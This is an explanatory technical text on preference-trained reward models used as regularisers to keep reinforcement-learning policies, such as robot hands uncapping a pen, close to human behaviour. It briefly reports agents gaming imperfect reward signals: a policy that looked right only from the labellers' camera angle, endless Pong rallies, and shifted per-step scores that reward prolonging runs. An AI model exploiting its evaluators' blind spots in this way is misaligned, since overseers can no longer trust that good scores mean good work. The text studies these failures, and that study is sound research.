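# Preference-trained reward models as regularisers that keep reinforcement-learning policies close to human behaviour

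## What it means to keep a trained policy close to human behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result numerically, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Systems trained this way often do their job well but in ways no person would choose: a robot hand finishes with its fingers twisted around each other, a simulated car drives too aggressively, or a language model writes text that people can hardly read.

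One remedy is to show people two recordings of the system at work and ask them which looks more human, or which they like better. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their answers and can then score any new behaviour. Engineers add that score to the original scoring rule while training continues. The reward model then serves as a regulariser, a term in the training objective that restricts how the system may do its job.

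In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for keeping a robot's behaviour close to a human's. People may feel unsafe beside a machine that moves strangely, and may doubt that it can do its work. The researchers also expect human-like movement to use less energy and put less strain on the joints. That seems plausible for a hand built like a human one, but they did not measure either effect.

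### One task, many solutions

Pulling the cap off a pen is a task that can illustrate most of the terms in this section. It comes from Bi-DexHands, a simulator that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built for *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*, in which two robot hands with the shape and size of a man's hand carry out everyday tasks. Chen and colleagues rate the task as easy, about the level of a seven-month-old child. Researchers still use it to test new methods, including *R^2E* (2026), which designs reward functions automatically.

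The policy is the trained system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the pen task, it is a neural network that takes in 428 numbers describing the situation (joint angles, velocities and forces, and the positions of the pen and cap). Thirty times a second, it returns 52 numbers that set 20 joints in each hand and move and turn the base of each hand. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in all or part of one run of the policy.

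The task reward is the score that measures whether the job is getting done. Write a for the distance from the left hand to the pen, b for the distance from the right hand to the cap, and c for the distance between pen and cap. At each step the policy earns

reward = exp(−10a) + exp(−10b) + 5c − 0.8

so it gains by bringing each hand to its part of the pen and by pulling the parts away from each other. Training looks for the policy with the largest total over a run. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.96 per step in the settings that Chen and colleagues used for most tasks, so a reward that arrives one second later is worth about 0.29 of its face value. That favours haste.

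The formula has no term for the fingers. Forty of the policy's 52 outputs set finger and wrist joints, and these affect the reward only through the distances a, b and c. If both hands are 0.05 from their targets and the cap is 0.1 from the pen, the reward is 0.91 whether the fingers curl round the barrel as a person's would or two of them are crossed behind it. A very large number of policies therefore earn the same total or nearly the same. Which one training produces depends on the random numbers it started from, which movements the hand happened to make early on, and which motions the algorithm could most easily improve, but not on how the result looks to a person.

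A policy can have a high success rate and still behave unlike a human. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hand to open a door. With one standard algorithm, it succeeded in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle down with the back of the hand and pulled without grasping it. One person who watched the video wrote that the wrist "performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely."

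Engineers usually correct such habits by fine-tuning, which means training a working policy further with a changed objective. The pen policy would first learn to remove the cap using only the task reward, then train further with some restraint added.

### Four restraints

The oldest way to restrain a policy is a hand-written penalty. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to move from recorded human motion, penalises abrupt changes of action, joint torque, feet that slide along the ground and foot jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *Log2Motion* (2026) simulates a finger tapping a touchscreen, and penalises jerk and muscle activation because people's movements are smooth and economical. Such penalties take little compute and are easy to inspect. But somebody has to think of each fault in advance, express it as a formula and choose its weight, and smoothness or economy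 is only part of what makes a movement look human. When Ding and colleagues penalised torque and energy in their robot hands, the joints became stiffer, and the fingers stayed too straight to twist the cap off a bottle.

A KL penalty works by comparison with a second policy, the reference policy, which stays fixed during training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ in the same situation, it is the sum over all actions of π(action) × ln[π(action)/ρ(action)]. Suppose that at some moment the hand can either curl its fingers or cross them. The reference policy curls them with probability 0.9 and crosses them with probability 0.1, while the trained policy does each half the time. The divergence is

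0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

It would be zero if the two policies agreed, and it grows without limit as the trained policy comes to favour actions that the reference policy almost never takes. Training then maximises the task reward minus some multiple of the divergence. With a multiple of 0.2, the crossed fingers cost about 0.1 each time this moment comes round, and the habit survives only if it brings in more task reward than that. (A real hand chooses from a continuous range of joint positions, so an integral replaces the sum.)

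A KL penalty keeps a policy close to human behaviour only if the reference policy came from human behaviour in some way, because the penalty preserves whatever the reference policy does. If the reference is the pen policy from the first stage of training, the penalty preserves crossed fingers. The training algorithm TRPO and one version of the algorithm PPO use KL divergence differently. As Chen and colleagues set out, TRPO limits the divergence at each update and this version of PPO penalises it, but both measure it from the policy as it stood just before the update. This keeps each update small, but over thousands of updates the policy can still move any distance.

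Demonstrations record human behaviour directly, and the simplest way to use them is to write a formula that scores how close the policy is to a recorded motion. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) rewards a robot for matching the joint orientations and the hand and foot positions of a reference motion, and adds hand-written penalties. The score can also be learned. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, and a classifier can learn to tell recordings of humans from recordings of the policy. Demonstrations can also supply the reference policy for a KL penalty, and this reference policy is then called an anchor policy.

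All of this requires someone who can demonstrate the task. For a robot hand, that often requires a glove or other tracking equipment, and then a conversion from human joints to robot joints, which introduces errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that demonstrations do not generally determine a single reward, and that a system that learns from them has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator.

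Preference comparisons are easier for people to provide. A person who could not steer 52 joint and base settings, or write down what is wrong with a grip, can still watch two videos of the pen task and choose the better one. *HumanTracker* (2026) argues more generally that pairwise judgements are useful where people recognise quality more readily than researchers can express it as a fixed formula. The reward model learns scores that predict these choices, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores. Unlike a penalty on torque, such a score can respond to faults that nobody listed beforehand. However, the score is an estimate from a limited number of judgements, and training will push the policy towards whatever it rates highly, even where the rating is wrong.

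### Three meanings of "human-like"

Researchers use "human-like" to mean at least three things: that a behaviour matches what people do, that observers judge it to be human, or that people prefer it. For a hand trained to uncap a pen, one could compare its joint angles with recordings of people uncapping pens, ask viewers which of two videos shows a person, or ask people which hand they would rather work beside. People might well prefer a hand that moves more slowly and carefully than anyone does, even if it matches the recordings less closely.

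Driving is a real case of this. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that people want an autonomous car to copy their own style. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they *thought* was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively. So a policy that copied these drivers exactly would still disappoint them, and asking them which car "drives like you" would probably measure how they think they drive. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found a similar pattern. Most participants favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style that mirrored their own. The study also suggests that people may accept more aggressive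 driving as they come to trust the technology, in which case a score learned from today's preferences would go out of date.

Observers can also rate synthetic behaviour as more human-like than real human behaviour. The GENEA Challenge is a competition that compares systems for generating gestures to accompany speech with motion capture of real people. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) reports that nearly all the entries in the 2022 round scored well below the real motion, but one synthetic entry in each of the two divisions scored significantly above it. The organisers warn against calling this "superhuman" motion, since the winning entries were still far from the top of the scale and motion capture loses part of what a speaker's body does. In the following round, according to *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023), no entry beat the real motion, though two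 came close. The real motion again fell well short of a perfect score, perhaps because the recording or the plain animated figure used to display it affected the ratings.

Guo and colleagues measured both properties on the same agents by computing how closely each agent's trajectories resembled human ones and asking 19 evaluators which of two videos showed a person. The agents they built from short segments of human motion did best on both. Among the lower-ranked agents, those trained with an algorithm called IQL resembled the human recordings more closely, on average, than those trained with another, RLPD, on all four similarity measures. Yet evaluators mistook the RLPD agents for people in 24% of the pairings and the IQL agents in only 13%. This gap is weak evidence, because each agent received only 76 judgements and the difference comes to about eight answers. Still, it shows why a result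 for one property cannot replace a result for the other.

Some recent work separates matching human motion from satisfying human preferences. *MotionRFT* (2026), which fine-tunes models that generate human motion from text, trains one scoring component on people's preferences and another to tell real motion from generated motion. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) adds preference training to a similar generator on the grounds that fitting recorded motion closely does not guarantee that the result looks right.

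Learned scores can also replace observers' judgements. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) trains models to predict whether human judges would take a character's movement through a video game to be a person's. What a reward model learns to predict depends on how the question to people is worded. Although the title of Ding and colleagues' paper refers to human preference, they asked people to choose the video with the more human-like behaviour. Their reward model therefore predicts which behaviour observers judge to be human, and may not predict which hand people would rather have.

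### The reward model as goal and as regulariser

Preference comparisons entered reinforcement learning as a way to define the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to 2011, when two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently proposed inferring what a system should do from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of numerical rewards. The early methods handled small problems and relied on hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used neural networks instead of those features and had people compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human judgement was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip,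 a task that had no ready-made reward function. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later.

In those experiments the policy received no task reward at all. The people comparing clips had a short description of the task, and their answers were the only information about what counted as success. Kaufmann and colleagues make this part of the scope of their survey: human feedback must be the only source of truth about the objective, and they leave out forms of guidance that supplement an objective already given. By that standard a preference-trained regulariser uses the tools of RLHF for a different job. Ding and colleagues keep the task reward and maximise

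task reward + weight × reward model's score

and they contrast this expressly with the use that Christiano and colleagues made of the reward model, which was to guide the policy towards completing the task.

Whether the reward model serves as the goal or as a regulariser matters most when the model is poor. Suppose it gives every trajectory the same score. A policy trained on that score alone has nothing to learn from, but if the score is only a regulariser, the policy still learns to uncap the pen, with the fingers in whatever position training happens to find. Suppose instead that the model gives its highest score to a hand that hardly moves. Using that score as the goal produces a motionless hand, while using it as a regulariser does so only if the weight is large enough for the score for stillness to outweigh the reward for removing the cap. The results of regularisation therefore depend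 a good deal on the choice of weight, and evaluating them requires measuring both task success and human-likeness in a stated sense, because improving one may worsen the other.

Language models, by contrast, are usually trained to maximise the reward model's score, while a KL penalty limits how far they move from an earlier version of the model.

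## Collecting the human comparisons

A reward model learns about people only from the comparisons they make, whether its score serves as the goal or as a regulariser. Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for collecting these comparisons in 2017. While a policy trained, their software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from its runs and sent them to contractors, who took three to five seconds on average to compare each pair. The researchers used 700 answers for each simulated robot task, 5,500 for each Atari game and 900 for the backflip. The reward model trained on these answers while the policy trained on the reward model's scores, so earlier answers affected the behaviour shown in later clips.

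Each step of this procedure involves a choice that affects what the reward model can learn, beginning with which behaviours people get to see.

### Producing behaviours to compare

Ding and colleagues report that policies trained from different random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices) are likely to end up with very few styles, or only one, unless something makes them differ. Suppose an engineer trains ten policies to uncap a pen, changing only the seed. Many finger positions earn the same task reward, but the ten runs share a reward formula, a simulator, a learning algorithm and a pressure to finish quickly. A half-trained hand can find by chance, and quickly improve, far fewer motions than would work, so the runs tend to find the same ones.

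They add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each action *a* that the new policy takes, the term is the average, over the policies already trained, of

−1 / (1 + ln π(*a*))

where π(*a*) is the probability that an existing policy gives to that action. The slope of this expression with respect to ln π(*a*) is 1/(1 + ln π(*a*))², which is always positive. Each small training step therefore pushes the new policy towards actions that the existing ones rarely take, and the push fades once an action is already very unlikely for them. (The expression has no value where ln π(*a*) is exactly −1, so an implementation presumably needs a safeguard there.)

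Diversity rose modestly on the researchers' own index, from 53.0 to 58.7 for a task in which one hand passes an object to the other, but only from 77.9 to 78.4 for the pen task. The extra term did not noticeably lower success rates. The more usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly. It gave lower average success on all three tasks the researchers compared, and slightly less diversity on the pen task than no remedy.

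The candidate policies need to be diverse because the reward model can't learn from comparisons about a behaviour that none of the candidates shows. If every policy uncaps the pen with crossed fingers, labellers can rank the crossed grips by speed or steadiness, but their answers don't cover a curled grip. The reward model will still score a curled grip, since a network returns a number for any input, but that score is an unchecked guess. Accidental correlations are a subtler problem. If the only policies with natural-looking fingers also happen to move slowly, the labellers' answers don't show whether the slow movement or the curled fingers made the behaviour look human.

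Candidates also go out of date as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless repetitive rallies. They therefore collected comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert likewise advises that the most useful comparisons for language models come from the model in training or a closely related model.

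Recordings from very early in training are a poor source of comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people may find it unnatural to choose between a very bad run and an irrelevant one. Ding and colleagues kept only policies that could complete the task. This filter seems especially sensible for a regulariser. If one hand uncaps the pen and the other drops it, many viewers will choose the hand that succeeded, which repeats what the task reward already measures.

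### Choosing the pairs

A thousand recordings make 499,500 possible pairs, so a thousand answers cover about one pair in five hundred. The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. The main alternative is to ask about pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers so far, drew ten times as many pairs as they meant to show, and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

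Models can disagree about which of two clips a labeller will pick, or they can agree that the choice is close. For a disputed pair, the three models might put the chance that a labeller picks the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For an evenly matched pair, all three might put it at 0.5. The average is the same, but the variance is 0.11 for the disputed pair and zero for the even one. Researchers who select pairs by high variance would therefore choose the disputed pair, where an answer will help to show which model is wrong. Some researchers instead use average entropy, which is 0.45 for the disputed pair and 0.69 for the even one. This favours clips that a person would find hardest to tell apart, and Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that it suits this purpose.

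Evidence for choosing questions by uncertainty is mixed. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it often does better than random choice, but random choice has been surprisingly competitive in some experiments. Christiano and colleagues found that their own rule made results worse on some tasks. An uncertain pair may show behaviour that the policy no longer produces, or it may nearly duplicate the previous question. Other methods therefore favour recent recordings, spread a batch of questions over different kinds of behaviour, or favour questions that people can answer easily. If a labeller is consistent and ranks A above B and B above C, a program can also infer that A ranks above C without asking.

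For a regulariser, it can also make sense to pair each new recording with one from a fixed reference policy, such as the policy before fine-tuning. The current policy's share of wins then measures progress on the same scale in every round. But answers become less informative as the policy improves. An answer carries at most one bit when each side wins half the time, and at most 0.29 bits when the current policy wins 95% of the time.

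Such pairs may also teach the wrong distinction. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* trained classifiers on video-game recordings labelled only by whether a person or a trained agent had produced them. The best classifiers identified the source of 85% of new recordings and matched human judges well on pairs of a person and an agent, but every classifier did poorly on pairs of two agents. A reward model trained only to compare recordings from new and old policies could likewise learn to recognise which policy made a recording without learning much about what people liked in it. Fine-tuning mostly has to choose between very similar policies, so some of the pairs should come from similar policies too.

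### Showing the recordings and taking the answer

A clip has to be long enough for people to understand what is happening. Christiano and colleagues found that for very short clips, people spent most of their time working out the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Single frames did much worse than clips. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many answers as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

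Clips do not suit every task. In the Atari game Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Ding and colleagues returned to whole trajectories because their tasks were short and a fragment of one is hard to judge. Each answer took 10 to 20 seconds. Whole trajectories take longer to compare than clips, and the answer doesn't show which moment decided it.

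The way recordings are shown to judges can reveal which player is human or hide flaws in the behaviour. In the game recordings for *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, human players had to stop the recording by hand, so their characters stood still at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of those videos because viewers could otherwise have identified the human from the pause alone. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, cite a study in which judges assessed game characters more accurately from a third-person view than from a first-person view. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a policy that learned a behaviour which looked right only from the labellers' camera angle.

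Christiano and colleagues let raters choose from four answers: left, right, equally good, and unable to compare. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded "unable to compare". The distinction is useful because a tie trains the reward model to give both clips similar scores, while "unable to compare" gives no information about the scores. A single "not sure" button, like the one Ding and colleagues used, mixes the two.

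Several other formats are in use:

- **Graded comparisons.** Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers often reduce the answer to which side won before they train the reward model, so the extra detail is lost.
- **Rankings.** Putting four recordings in order gives six pairwise comparisons at once, though they are not independent: a labeller who misjudges one recording gets up to three of them wrong.
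- **Ratings.** A score from 1 to 5 for each recording lets a program compare any two of them later. But Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that ratings and rankings of the same material imply significantly different preferences.
- **Reasons.** Labellers can explain a choice in free text, or answer separately for each of several written rules. Reasons help researchers see what a label means, and reasons chosen from a fixed list can also help to train the reward model.

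Researchers sometimes require labellers to choose one option and say how certain they are. Stated certainty can be a poor guide to which answers to discard. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), a study of game characters, found the same median certainty for two agents, although the median judge identified the person 83% of the time against one agent and 50% against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a language-model project in which leaving out low-confidence answers generally did not improve the reward model.

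### What the question asks

"Which is more human-like?" and "Which do you prefer?" can produce opposite labels for the same pair. One judge in the study by Milani and colleagues saw a character bump into a wall and then correct its course, and took this as a sign of a human player because it is "something humans do when they get distracted". Someone choosing a robot to carry dishes would presumably count the same bump as a fault. Neither of the two navigation studies asked viewers what they preferred, so they can't show how often the two answers differ.

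Judges can interpret the same question differently. Milani and colleagues asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", then examined 53 of the written explanations to see how judges had understood the question. Eleven treated it as a question about how people control a game character, and only two clearly had real-world movement in mind (one objected that such a long jump would badly hurt a person). The other 40 could have meant either. The researchers suspect that earlier questions about gaming experience had led people to think about games. They recommend asking about both game control and real-world movement, side by side so that the contrast is obvious, or describing the situation that judges should imagine.

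Labellers also need to know which kind of human to have in mind. Otherwise, one may compare a robot hand with a surgeon's and another with a toddler's. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that children, older people, novices and professionals play the same game very differently, and they cite a study in which skill accounted for the largest differences in style. Milani and colleagues told their judges to assume a competent player who knew the map.

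Instructions can also improve the data. Christiano and colleagues told people comparing clips of a four-legged robot to prefer those in which it was "standing upright". Their answers trained the robot significantly better than error-free artificial answers computed from the true reward. Comparisons therefore reflect the instructions as well as the people who followed them, and anyone who wants to know what a reward model predicts needs a record of both.

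### What observers rely on

The two navigation studies give the most detailed evidence on how people judge human-likeness in movement. Both used the same commercial video game, in which a character has to reach one of 16 places on a map, and both showed judges two videos side by side.

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* recruited 60 people through internal mailing lists and divided them between two surveys. Each person saw ten pairs, of which six showed a human player and an agent, and four showed two agents. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as the distance and direction of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Milani and colleagues repeated the comparisons between human players and both agents, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also added their own agent, which had finer control over turning and hand-written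 penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. Each worker judged six pairs.

| Study | Agent shown against a person | Judges | How often judges picked the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* | Hybrid | 30 | 84% (mean) |
| *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* | Symbolic | 30 | 77% (mean) |
| Milani and colleagues | Hybrid | 50 | 83% (median) |
| Milani and colleagues | Symbolic | 50 | 83% (median) |
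| Milani and colleagues | With penalties and finer turning | 92 | 50% (median) |

All three agents in the later study reached the goal about equally fast, so skill does not explain the difference. Milani and colleagues conclude that their agent passes the test because the 95% confidence interval for the median includes 50%. This standard is rather lenient, because each judge saw only six pairs. Individual accuracy therefore moves in steps of 17 percentage points, and the median can stay at 50% even if judges have a small but real ability to spot the agent. All 92 judges also saw the same six pairs, and another six might have been easier. Still, the drop from 83% to 50% is large.

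The 2021 judgements are hard to reduce to a single score for each agent. When judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the hybrid agent more human-like, 78% of the time in one survey and 62% in the other. But the hybrid agent was also easier to tell from a person (84% against 77%), and Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those two figures would predict that it wins only 39% of direct comparisons. This inconsistency may be due to chance, since different people judged different videos in the two surveys and the difference between 84% and 77% is barely significant. The gap between 78% and 62% is more robust, and it concerns the same two agents. The researchers had matched the videos on their main characteristics, and suggest that the other pairs judges saw may have influenced them. If so, the label for a pair depends partly on the rest of the session, and each session should mix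 different kinds of pairs.

Milani and colleagues classified 395 written explanations to find out what judges were looking at. Judges most often mentioned smooth movement, sensible response to the surroundings and apparent purpose. They usually took more of each as a sign of a person and less as a sign of a machine. Smoothness made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a character human-like and about 49% of the reasons for calling one unlike a human. Judges' familiarity with games did not predict their accuracy.

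People do not always know why they made a decision, so their written reasons are weak evidence on their own. The researchers designed the agent with penalties to turn more smoothly and avoid walls, and judges could no longer pick it out, which provides a partial check on those reasons. Because the changes were made together, the result does not show which of them mattered.

Judges could also use the same cue in opposite ways, which is more troubling for a reward model. Those who identified people accurately tended to cite smooth movement as a sign of a human, while less accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. If both groups label the same pairs, their answers partly cancel out, and the reward model learns a weaker preference for smoothness than either group holds. The cues may also change with the technology. Świechowski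 and Ślęzak list perfect aim and instant reactions among the signs of a game-playing program, and a labeller who has learned to look for these may treat ordinary competence as evidence that a policy is not human.

### Disagreement, time and cost

The best figures on agreement between people come from work on language models, and Kaufmann and colleagues collect several of them. In a 2020 project by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, stayed in touch with them and gave them feedback. Their researchers and labellers agreed on summaries 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. Ouyang and colleagues also found about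 73% agreement among labellers they had screened.

For a choice between two options, people would agree 73% of the time if each independently gave the majority answer 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). This is a rough estimate because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is surely false. A reward model that always predicted the majority answer would match only about 84% of individual answers, so a test score in the low eighties might be close to the best possible.

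Some disagreement between labellers is useful because it shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. If everyone always preferred a curled grip to a half-curled one, and a half-curled grip to a crossed one, the answers would give the order of the three grips but not the distances between them. A split of 60 to 40 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another shows which gap is larger. This works only if the labellers share a view and differ by chance. Where they hold different views, as with smoothness, the averaged score may not match any labeller's preferences. Methods that estimate each labeller's reliability usually assume shared preferences, so they could misclassify a minority view as carelessness.

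Christiano and colleagues measured the effect of imperfect human answers by training other policies on artificial, error-free answers. On most Atari games, policies trained on human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the same number of artificial answers. They often did about as well as policies trained on 40% fewer artificial answers. The researchers suggest that any shortfall came from mistakes, differences between contractors and an uneven pace of work. When contractors answer many questions in one burst, the labels cover only a short period of the policy's training. Labellers also get tired and bored, and their views can shift as they see more examples.

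Simple visual comparisons are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. An answer that takes 10 to 20 seconds costs four to eight cents at $15 an hour, the average rate Milani and colleagues paid. Comparing language-model outputs can cost far more. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 over roughly six weeks as small. Teams spend most of the first weeks on calibration and have to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones.

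### Comparisons made by language models

Partly because of these costs, many teams have a model make the comparisons. Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF use no human data, and that nobody outside the leading developers knows what mix of human and machine comparisons those developers use.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed, using comparisons from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The model received the robot's state only as numbers, sampled at evenly spaced moments, and judged which of two trajectories was better on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, with a separate prompt for each. When the reward model was trained on 500 pairs, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward on all four kinds of terrain.

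Asking separately about speed, stability and smoothness seems to have helped. On 100 test pairs, the model's answers agreed with the expert's reward formula 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, compared with 63% when the researchers asked for one overall verdict in a single prompt. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers checked the overall verdict against the whole formula and the other answers against parts of it. A more important limitation is that no person judged the trajectories. The results show that a language model can recover much of what an engineer would have written down, but not whether observers would find the walk natural or like it.

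The prompts were also quite specific. Under the stability prompt, the robot's body had to stay very close to a set height, and even small deviations counted noticeably against a trajectory. Somebody had therefore decided in advance what good walking consists of and described it in words instead of equations. This saves work, but like a hand-written penalty, the description covers only the faults that somebody thought to list.

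Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could in principle detect others. Chen and colleagues mention several projects that use them for robot training, including RL-VLM-F, but warn that a single frame contains little information about motion. This seriously limits their use for judging human-likeness, because people rely heavily on smoothness. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. In the walking experiments, one query per pair led to nearly the same final result as several.

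Machine comparisons might still predict human ones well, since language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. To find out, researchers would need to ask people the same question about a sample of the same pairs, and check whether the model agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. The sample should include pairs of similar policies, where the classifiers in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* failed. Researchers should also check whether the model's errors favour one kind of movement. Random errors largely average out over thousands of labels, but if a model consistently favours stiff, steady movement, the reward model will learn to score it higher and training will push the policy towards it.

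## Training the reward model on the comparisons

Each comparison, whether made by a person or a language model, is only a choice between two behaviours. To turn these choices into numerical scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model.

### From a choice to a loss

Imagine that every trajectory has a true score, and that a labeller perceives each score with some random error and picks the trajectory that seems better. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, if the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. For trajectories A and B with scores R(A) and R(B), this gives

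P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Normally distributed errors would give a similar curve, the Thurstone model, but the logistic version has simpler formulas.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' answers as probable as possible. The probability of many independent answers is the product of their individual probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The loss for one answer is therefore −ln of the probability the model assigned to it.

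Suppose the reward model scores a curled grip on the pen at 1.2 and a crossed grip at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the curled grip with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chooses the curled grip and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeller chooses the crossed grip. A model that scored every trajectory equally would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every answer.

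The lower the probability the model assigned to an answer, the more that answer changes the scores. Choosing the curled grip raises its score and lowers the other with a strength of 0.31, the probability the model assigned to the crossed grip. Choosing the crossed grip moves the scores the other way with a strength of 0.69. An "equally good" answer counts as half of each choice, so it moves the two scores closer together with a net strength of 0.19.

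Careless answers can badly distort training under this formula. If two trajectories' scores differ by 6, the model gives the lower-scoring one a 0.25% chance of being preferred, so one mistaken click produces a loss of 6 and a gradient of almost the maximum size. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The same mistake then produces a loss of about 3 and a gradient only about 4% as large.

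### From a trajectory to its steps

Reinforcement learning works best with a score at every step, but each label applies to a whole clip or trajectory. The network therefore usually scores each step, and R is defined as the sum of those scores. A label then pushes up the score of every step in the chosen trajectory and pushes down the score of every step in the other, with equal strength.

The model can still learn which steps mattered, because a network tends to give similar scores to similar steps. If the hands in both trajectories reach for the pen in the same way, training raises the score of the reaching steps in one and lowers it in the other, and the two changes roughly cancel. Crossed fingers appear only in the losing trajectory, so their score falls. Over hundreds of comparisons, the scores should come to reflect the differences that labellers care about rather than those they ignore.

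This works less well for long trajectories, which differ in many ways at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that full trajectories can make it hard to assign credit to particular steps, and says that shorter segments resolve the problem. But shorter segments can miss faults that take time to appear. *HumanTracker* is a benchmark for policies that make a humanoid robot copy recorded human motion. Its reward model takes up to five seconds of motion and averages its internal results over the frames to produce a single score, rather than summing scores for each step. Agreement with human judges rose steadily as the clip length increased from one second to five, because sliding feet, drift and recovery from a stumble develop gradually. A policy trained on such a score would receive it only once per clip, and the learning algorithm would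 have to work out which of 250 frames were responsible for it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to every trajectory's score doesn't change any predicted preference, because each prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, become 6.2 and 5.4, which still differ by 0.8. The addition is also harmless when the policy trains on the scores, since every trajectory gets the same bonus.

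A constant added at every *step* is more dangerous. It also cancels between clips of equal length, so it can't be detected from the comparisons. But suppose a run ends when the cap comes off, and the hand can remove it in 50 or 100 steps with equally natural movements. If each step scores −0.1, the quick run totals −5 and the slow one −10. Adding 0.3 to every step changes the totals to 10 and 20, so the policy now gets more reward for taking longer.

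In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that summed scores have this weakness in any task where runs can end at different times. In their example, a robot on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If a shift makes the points positive, the best policy avoids the goal for ever. They report that summed scores performed catastrophically in their tasks of this kind until they added a workaround.

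Comparing whole trajectories of different lengths allows the constant in the per-step reward to be estimated, but the model can then learn to penalise length instead of the faults that occur more often in long runs.

Christiano and colleagues removed the problem by making episodes fixed in length or continuous. They penalised a simulated robot for falling instead of ending the run, because, they said, the end of an episode reveals information about the task. They also shifted and rescaled the learned scores to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. The mean of zero is a convention, since the comparisons give no evidence for it. It seems sensible for a regulariser if the mean is taken over the current policy's own steps, because prolonging an ordinary run then adds roughly nothing to the total score.

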